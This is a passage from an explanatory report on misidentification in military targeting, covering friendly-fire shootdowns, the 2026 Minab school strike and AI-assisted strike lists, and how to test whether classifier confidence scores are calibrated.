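The investigation blamed the captain most. It called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong in light of everything the captain could have known. It acknowledged that the equipment was deficient and the crew insufficiently proficient, but found that the captain could have understood and compensated for both problems.

Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had offered a different account in February 2025, months before the report came out. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO, he argued that the Navy tends to settle on a "sacrificial captain" to avoid harder questions. His information came from unnamed people who knew parts of the story.

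By this account, Aegis sends a final IFF query before every shot and does not fire if it gets a valid encrypted reply. The IFF software had faults unknown to the ship's crew, and three kinds of message tended to get stuck in it: encrypted IFF replies, the position reports that aircraft send over Link 16, and reports from the sailors who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. One of those sailors recognized the jet and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck and nobody told the captain aloud. Navy engineers had known since 2021 that such reports could get stuck.

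Another sailor had earlier received a valid IFF reply from the jet. Then the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, a sailor labeled it a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile. The network that shares radar data between ships and aircraft might have preserved the jet's identity, but it was also down.

The later investigation supports much of this account. Its list of the ship's deficiencies includes the IFF system, the Link 16 position reports and the data-sharing network. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that connects the Gettysburg with other forces. The report of a stuck button and the claim that the Navy knowingly delivered faulty software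 still rest on Eyer's sources.

Both explanations can be true. A captain cannot compensate for a software fault that nobody has disclosed. But the crew had seen the IFF equipment fail repeatedly, and they did not need to understand the code to stop trusting it. News of the failures did not reach the people who needed it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the responsibility for failing to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

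Eyer also writes that, with the group under attack that night, its ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, a friendly aircraft becomes a target if the IFF system fails to identify it. The final query before launch does not protect the aircraft if the reply gets stuck. The 1987 Patriot manual describes the same weakness, since that system skipped its last IFF check when the equipment was out of order.

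Automation was therefore largely at fault, though no software is known to have classified the jets as missiles. The automated systems failed to deliver the evidence that the jets were friendly, and this failure was not obvious to the people on watch.

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. Officials said the software repairs were still under way. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region by then, and the officer who spoke to reporters said their crews had been at risk from faults in the Aegis code. Hodges left the Gettysburg about a month after the incident, at the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has not published any punishments.

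In February 2024, during the same campaign, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake. According to Business Insider, the missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### The losses of 2026

Much less is known about two incidents in the war between the United States and Iran. On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued within a day, called the shootdown a mistake and announced an investigation, but did not explain how the mistake happened. The loss of three aircraft in one incident suggests a more lasting problem than a single bad reading, such as a failed IFF link or a mistaken belief about who was in the area, but this is only a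 guess.

On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, in its first public explanation, Central Command cited a preliminary assessment that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft was to blame (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Iranian officials had already claimed that an American plane was responsible. A full investigation is under way, and it is not clear whether anything hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Military officials have not identified the other aircraft or said whether it fired.

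None of these statements assigns a role to automated recognition, so neither incident is yet evidence for or against it. To judge either one, a reviewer would need to know how the shooter's display identified the aircraft, whether the IFF equipment was working on both the shooter and the aircraft, and who or what chose the target.

After the F-16 incident, the Pentagon's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for the engagement of American or allied forces by friendly units. He argued that there is nothing friendly about such incidents and that troops deserve accurate language. Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, noted that it was unclear whether the change reflected greater precision or an effort to reframe such accidents. The new term is arguably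 less precise, because in ordinary English it would include shooting down an airliner by mistake, which the Pentagon's definition leaves out. Anyone searching official records will now need both terms.

### Where each identification failed

| Case | Point of failure | What the equipment reported | What the crew believed | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | People misread or misreported good data | A climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF reply | A descending F-14 | A look at the altitude trend and a match with the airline timetable |
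| Patriot, 2003 | Software misclassified aircraft, or possibly a false track in the second case | A missile | A missile | A working IFF reply or an identification from another sensor |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Crew misaligned the system | A real aircraft in the wrong direction | An approaching attacker | Verification of the alignment and permission from the command center |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly identification did not reach the crew | Unknown aircraft | Cruise missiles | A warning that IFF had failed and a prompt order to cease fire |
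| F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| F-16 near Hormuz, December 2026 | Targeting by another U.S. aircraft, details not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

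## Wrong targets on AI-assisted strike lists

The crews who shot down friendly jets and airliners had minutes at most to identify something moving through the air. A planned strike on a building allows more time, because the building doesn't move and analysts may have listed it as a target years earlier. The error can then come from a record that was once correct but is now out of date, and a sharp image of the building may not reveal it.

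### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were asking parents by phone to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

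The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. A commercial image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

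In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that a building listed as a naval facility in the official target database was no longer one. The analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that had no link to the database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the listing. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

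Officers at U.S. Central Command took the strike's coordinates from this outdated information, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, the Associated Press reported in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

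CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If that is right, the commanders had reason to have the site checked again, and so a chance to prevent the strike, even without knowing about the analyst's note.

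Other safeguards were weak or optional. American doctrine does not require "target vetting", a check of the intelligence behind a target, and it is unclear whether anyone began vetting this building. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites was well known to be out of date. Bloomberg reported that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

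Old imagery may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, making them newer than the picture that already showed a playground. Someone may have looked at the school and mistaken it for a naval facility because the record listed it as one.

### The death toll and the unpublished report

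Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final figure as 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and estimates a total of 157 to 168. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Cohen attributes the highest count, 182 (168 children and 14 adults), to Iranian state media. But the Associated Press cites the same media for 168 deaths in all, so the higher count may be a misunderstanding. The Airwars range is the best documented because it is based on victims identified by name.

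The Pentagon has not published any findings. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a report in April, but it was still unreleased on November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

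In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It judged that the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence", Crust News reported. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

### What AI contributed

American forces planned strikes in Iran with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they had relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Staff had prepared many of them in advance, but the pace still indicates how much checking was needed.

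AI's role in choosing the school is less certain. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigators listed overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than Bloomberg's account.

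If staff did expect Maven to warn them, they made a similar mistake to the crew of the USS Gettysburg, who treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft. The lack of a warning is reassuring only if the software was checking for the problem and could detect it.

Nobody has shown that AI selected the school, or that image-recognition software mistook it for a military building. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role.

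In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. That account appeared six months before Bloomberg's, and the two are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and reliance on software may have made others less likely to question it.

Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had such software. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. The essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that American analysts had filed the whole Minab compound as a single target. This is a guess, but it would explain how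 a building could stay on the target list after it was no longer part of the base.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The Israeli system Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspects at its peak. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use, about two weeks into the war.

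If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of wrongful deaths. The true error rate could also have been higher or lower, because the threshold for marking someone changed during the war, according to the officers. A lower threshold adds less certain identifications, so the error rate in a sample drawn under one threshold may not apply to a list made under another.

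One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or rescue worker whose communications resembled a militant's. It would also miss a man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, which the officers named as another source of error. In that case, as in Minab, the record had not been updated after a change of user.

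Records of where people were could go out of date within hours. The army often bombed suspects at home, and the officers described delays between the alert that a man had come home and the strike on his house. Sometimes he had left by then, and the bomb killed his family.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The six officers' accounts are specific but anonymous. The army has not published the sample, its definition of an error or any review records, which would show whether the independent examinations took place and how long they lasted.

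### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven

Evidence from many strikes would be more useful than individual cases, but little is public. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced early Maven software in December 2017. Developers had trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country to find people and vehicles in video. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

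The Intercept published the same analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Comparing the periods before and after December 2017 cannot show that AI caused the rise, because Maven was not the only thing that changed. Many readers will still take the headline to mean that it did, which is a much stronger claim than finding no evidence of a benefit.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not kill civilians. The military also attacked more often, with U.S. Africa Command reporting 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had remained as dangerous to civilians, that increase alone would have raised civilian deaths by 80%.

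Dividing deaths by strikes would account for the number of strikes but not for the looser rules, which could make each strike more dangerous. Changes in the targets, or in how thoroughly journalists and rights groups investigated, could also affect the count. Whether AI helped is equally uncertain, since Maven might have prevented an even larger increase in deaths.

A better test would compare strikes made with Maven to similar strikes made without it, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military can do this, because it keeps secret which strikes the software aided. Until it publishes that comparison, the Somalia analysis is a good reason to doubt claims that Maven has protected civilians, but it does not show that Maven harmed them.

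Shabibi also recounts a 2019 strike in which Maven's role is known from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside.

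### The case that AI makes strikes more accurate

Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make the error in Minab. The strongest evidence for this is the amount of information available about the school. Air Force Times reported that the school had its own website and was active on social media, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings. Satellite images showed the new wall and a separate entrance. Software could compare thousands of target records with such sources in a night, which no human staff could do.

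Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Both ideas are sensible, but there are no public results on how many wrong targets such tools find or miss, or how often they raise false alarms.

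Speed is the better-documented benefit. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American Army corps using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. This is little evidence that the targets were correct, and Maven has been weak at recognizing objects, with an accuracy of roughly 60% according to Air Force Times.

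Software that lowers the error rate can also lead to more wrong strikes if it speeds up the work. Suppose a staff strikes 100 targets and 2% are wrong. If software halves the error rate but lets the staff strike 1,000 targets, wrong strikes rise from two to ten. Commanders could instead spend the saved time checking targets, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted by O'Connor, says militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible.

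Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers. Companies and regulators can count cars' crashes and miles, but after a strike someone has to establish whether the target was right. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

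Central Command did not do this promptly after Minab. By early July it had not ordered the last stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts study all the available intelligence. An American official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Central Command let only a few officers see the investigators' interviews, so other commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

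### Checking who uses a building now

Suppose a classifier labels a satellite image "two-story concrete building" with a confidence score of 0.97. Even if the label is correct and the score is well calibrated, both could have been the same for the Minab building when it belonged to the navy and after it became a school. The score concerns only classification. Whether the building is a lawful target depends on identification, which for a building means establishing who uses it now.

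A label such as "naval facility" on a strike list may only repeat an outdated database record. If testers take their answer key from the same database, they will mark the label correct and overestimate the classifier's accuracy. A reviewer should therefore ask where the test labels came from and when someone last confirmed them.

Several checks could have exposed the error in Minab:

| Check | Likely result in Minab |
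|---|---|
| Find the date of the newest evidence about how people use the building | Imagery about seven years old, despite repeated reviews |
| Search every intelligence tool for contrary notes, including tools with no link to the target database | The analyst's note from 2019 |
| Compare a current image with the one that first justified the label | A new wall, a separate entrance and playground markings |
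| Search public maps, business listings and websites | The school's own website |
| Confirm that each building in a compound still belongs to it | A school on land that had left the base |
| Look for the site on the no-strike list, and check the age of the list | A list known to be out of date, so a missing entry proved little |

The first check should use the date when someone last observed how people were using the building. Opening a record or approving it again can give it a recent date without adding new evidence.

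These checks take time, and commanders on the first day of a war have reasons to hurry, since surprise matters and some targets can move. But they can usually delay a strike on a building, and they can attack the targets that have passed while staff recheck the others. International law also requires attackers to verify their targets, whatever the pace of the campaign.

CNN's account suggests that a warning offers little protection if commanders can dismiss it for convenience. If a building's record is too old, the system should block the strike until someone adds new evidence of the building's current use. If a commander can override the block, the system should record who did so and why.

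## Measuring whether a confidence score is accurate

To find out how far to trust a classifier that labels an object "missile" with a score of 0.95, a reviewer needs to compare its scores with how often its labels were correct, across many cases with known answers. Current records of who uses a building and working transponders that identify approaching aircraft don't provide this information.

### Where the score comes from

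With only two classes, softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's raw numbers into scores, becomes very simple. If the raw number for missile exceeds the one for aircraft by d, the score for missile is:

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If one raw number leads the other by 3, the score is 0.95. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a tie gives 0.50. The score depends only on the lead, so raw numbers of 4 and 1 produce the same score as 104 and 101.

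A score of 0.95 means that one raw number is about 3 higher than the other. The formula doesn't use any record of right and wrong answers, so only testing can show whether answers with that score are right 95% of the time.

Training tends to push the scores too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small image classifier from 1998 with a much deeper one. The deeper network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A likely reason is that training tries to reduce a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising the scores. Raising the score for a correct answer from 0.95 to 0.99, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.051 to 0.010.

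### Comparing scores with results

A reliability diagram shows how closely a classifier's confidence scores match its accuracy. The tester runs the classifier on cases with known answers and groups its answers into bands by score, for example 0.9 to 1.0. For each band, the tester plots the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

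Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each band, the tester takes the gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction, and multiplies it by the band's share of all cases. The sum of these products is the ECE. Here is an invented test with 1,000 cases:

| Cases | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
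| 600 | 0.95 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 55% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | | | | **ECE = 0.075** |

The ECE of 0.075 understates the error in the top band, where the gap is 0.10. A weapon would fire on answers in that band. Based on their scores, about 30 of the 600 answers there should have been wrong, but 90 were wrong in the test.

Reviewers can guard against this by asking for the maximum calibration error as well, which is the largest gap in any band. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests it for risk-averse uses because an average can hide large errors. However, a band with only a few cases can show a large gap by chance. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) tested a classifier of military vehicles whose ECE was only 0.011, though its worst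 band was off by 0.66. Together, these figures imply that the band contained at most about 55 of the 3,502 test images. A reviewer would want to know the actual number, and whether those images had scores high enough to lead to a shot.

A more direct check is to count the errors among the answers that would lead to a shot. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem measure E99, the error rate among answers with a score of at least 0.99. A well-calibrated classifier should have an E99 below 1%. A reviewer can calculate the equivalent error rate for any threshold.

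The choice of bands also affects the result. Suppose half the answers in a band have a score of 0.92 and are right 99% of the time, while the other half score 0.98 and are right 91% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the band looks perfect even though its highest scores are the least reliable. Narrower bands would reveal the problem, but each would contain fewer cases and therefore more random error. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, random errors add up instead of canceling. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the measure tends to overestimate calibration error and that testers must choose the number of bands. A reviewer should therefore compare two classifiers' ECE only if the testers used the same bands and similar numbers of cases.

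### Correcting the scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. The tester divides all the raw numbers by a single number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. If there are two classes and their raw numbers differ by 3, the higher class gets a score of 0.95. Dividing by a temperature of 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the score to 0.82. The same class still comes first, so the classifier's accuracy does not change.

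To choose the temperature, the tester needs labeled cases that the classifier did not train on. A computer tries different temperatures on these cases and keeps the one that gives the lowest average penalty, using the same kind of penalty as in training. Guo and colleagues found that this worked very well on everyday photographs. For one network that sorted images into 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

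The correction can also raise scores. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes two classifiers of brain scans that were slightly underconfident. A temperature of about 0.62 cut their ECE from roughly 0.07 to 0.02.

Temperature scaling cannot make a classifier better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that it did not help decide which parts of an image to leave to a person. The software chose the least certain parts, and with two classes, scaling does not change which parts those are. But scaling can change which answers pass a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 and scaling lowers an answer's score from 0.95 to 0.82, an answer that used to pass will now fail. The threshold therefore needs to be checked again whenever the temperature changes.

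### Recent results on military vehicles and small targets

Lee and Kim's test is one of the closest public examples to automated target recognition. They used MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks and armored personnel carriers. The training images show the vehicles from 15 degrees above the horizontal, and the test images from 17 or 30 degrees. Lee and Kim trained three kinds of neural network:

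| Network | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy in the final test | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 100% | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| AConvNet | 98.6% | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 |

AConvNet was wrong on almost a quarter of the final test images and was badly overconfident, although its accuracy on those images had been 93% one round of training earlier. Validation, the check that developers make during training on cases they have held back, did not reveal the problem. Temperature scaling hardly helped. Lee and Kim's more elaborate correction, which uses the network's internal layers, still left an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085.

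ConvNet had the opposite problem. It made no mistakes on the validation set, so every increase in confidence reduced the penalty, and the fitted temperature was about 0.03. Dividing a lead of 0.2 by 0.03 raises the score from 0.55, a nearly even choice, to above 0.99. The correction doubled the ECE, although it reduced the maximum calibration error from 0.66 to 0.14. A reviewer should therefore ask how many mistakes the classifier made on the validation set, because a set with none can't show how confident the classifier is when it is wrong.

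Results for other kinds of sensor are mixed. *MUSE* (2026) reports that a classifier for millimeter-wave radio sensing was overconfident on all four of its datasets, and that temperature scaling cut the ECE by 45% to 70%. On everyday photographs, *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports ECEs of 0.044 to 0.102 for established methods of estimating uncertainty and 0.010 for its own method. None of these figures can replace a test of the weapon's own sensor and software.

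### Why accuracy is not enough

Two detectors can find targets equally well but have confidence scores that differ widely in reliability. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied the detection of people in thermal images taken from drones, where a person typically fills less than 0.1% of the image. They trained one detector on ordinary images and another on images in which they had altered the brightness of small blocks, which disrupted the usual relationship between people and their backgrounds.

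The detector trained on ordinary images scored 0.928 on mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding targets without raising false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The other detector scored 0.925. A buyer who compared only these scores would have chosen the first detector, even though its confidence was less reliable on low-contrast images, where its calibration error was 0.073 and the other's was 0.049.

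Zhang and Su also pasted people from low-contrast images onto high-contrast backgrounds. This raised the detector's confidence by about 0.15, after allowing for the effect of pasting, although the person's pixels had not changed. The reverse swap lowered it by about 0.11. The samples were small (44 and 36 cases), but the results are a good reason to test a classifier on the terrain where it will operate.

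The measured accuracy of a confidence score also depends on what the testers count as correct. They usually accept a detection if the software's box overlaps enough with the true box. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically has an overlap score of only 0.30. The usual minimum is 0.50, so the test counts the detection as wrong even though the box is on the person. The same shift would hardly matter for a large target. Before accepting a calibration figure, a reviewer should find out what the testers counted as correct and whether such an error could affect a shot.

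Well-calibrated scores can still fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. A classifier that gives every answer a score of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its correct and wrong answers all get the same score.

A system can also achieve a low ECE by answering only the easy cases. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested software for search-and-rescue (SAR) robots. When they moved from simulated images to real photographs, one model's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035, but the model had labeled only 1% of the pixels in the photographs, down from 6% in the simulation. Temperature scaling fitted on the simulated images then made the error on real photographs 18 times larger. A test report should therefore state how many cases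 the system left unanswered.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the top band of a reliability diagram contains 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 570 of them are right, so the band lies on the diagonal. Suppose also that 540 of the images show vehicles from the side and 60 show them from a steep angle. If the classifier is right on 535 of the side views, it is right on only 35 of the steep ones. A drone that views its targets from a steep angle would get a wrong answer in more than four cases out of ten, each with a score of about 0.95.

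Real detectors show differences at least as large. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, tested software that detects drones in thermal images. They measured its accuracy, not its calibration. Its mean average precision was 0.747 overall, 0.999 over water and 0.573 against buildings. The detector missed 12% of the drones over water and 64% of those against buildings, even though 43% of the training images had buildings in the background.

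Size and temperature mattered as well. The detector missed about 70% of drones smaller than 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 34% of those between 16 and 32 pixels across. When a drone was about as warm as its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 38% to 65%. The average for the whole test therefore depends heavily on the mix of easy and difficult scenes the testers chose.

A single temperature cannot fix such differences, because it moves all the scores in the same direction. In the invented example, lowering every score would make the steep views less overconfident but the side views more underconfident. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) criticizes temperature scaling for ignoring differences between individual cases.

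Testers can fix this by reporting results separately for each condition that could matter in use, such as range, sensor angle, background and weather. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) reports calibration separately for cloudy and cloud-free areas of satellite images. For a weapon, the most important breakdown is by what the object really was. A reviewer needs to know how many friendly aircraft and how many airliners the classifier labeled "missile" with a score above the threshold. If the test contained few airliners, even terrible results for them would barely change the average.

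Even if scores are accurate in every condition tested, that result applies only to similar circumstances. Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, and scores need correcting if hostile objects are rarer in service than in the test.

### How many trials a claim needs

A manufacturer may say that its classifier mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. A test with no errors supports this claim only if the test is large enough.

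Let p be the true error rate. The chance of getting one trial right is 1 − p, and the chance of getting n independent trials right in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, a statistician can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without an error, the bound is 0.1%. After only 100, it is 3%, which would be alarming where many friendly aircraft are flying.

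A single error raises the number of trials considerably:

| Claimed error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | about 475 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| Under 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | about 95,000 |

The last row is close to the rate at which Patriot units shot down coalition aircraft in 2003. Testing alone would be a very expensive way to show that a new system is safer.

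Only trials that could reveal the error being measured count toward the total. For the manufacturer's claim, each trial must involve a friendly aircraft, so thousands of correctly classified missiles don't count. If the claim concerns answers above a threshold, only those answers count. In the invented test of 1,000 cases, 60% of the answers fell in the top band, so testers would need about 5,000 cases to get 3,000 answers there. Separate claims for each combination of four ranges and five sensor angles would require 20 such tests. Testers who cannot run that many cases could instead aim for 300 error-free trials in each combination, which would support a weaker claim of an error rate under 1 in 100.

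### Near-identical images

The 3/n rule assumes the trials are independent. A hundred video frames of the same aircraft on the same approach are closer to one trial than to a hundred, because whatever causes the classifier to make an error in one frame will probably cause the same error in the next.

The thermal test by Lenhard and colleagues used 70,214 frames from 60 video sequences. If a detector made no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1 in 23,000 counting every frame, but 1 in 20 counting each sequence once. The correct bound lies between these because frames from the same sequence are similar but not identical. For a firing rule, 1 in 20 is the safer figure to use.

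Argüello Ron and colleagues measured this effect in several models, one of which classified 11,413 small patches cut from 72 photographs. Its ECE appeared clearly worse on real images than in simulation when they treated every patch as independent, but counting by photograph made the margin of error about three times as wide, and the difference could have been due to chance. Zhang and Su also count by image, partly so that a cluttered scene with 20 false detections does not weigh 20 times as much as a scene with one.

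The same problem arises when developers divide their data. If frames from one flight are in both the training set and the test set, the classifier can do well by recognizing that flight. Lenhard and colleagues kept each video sequence within a single set, and for one dataset they trained on recordings from a harbor and tested on recordings from a university campus. Developers also need separate data for choosing the temperature, because a correction will look better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones.

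Repeated testing can also undermine a result. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test without an error. If a company tests 20 versions with that error rate on fresh data, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same test images is worse, because developers can fix the errors they have seen without improving the classifier on other images. A reviewer should ask for the results of every attempt and for a final test on data the developers have never had.

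### American and British test guidance

A Department of Defense manual (2024) sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational testing, the intended users operate a system under realistic conditions, which can reveal problems that a set of labeled images cannot. For testing during development, the department has issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The office responsible for these guidebooks acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that methods for assessing AI are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

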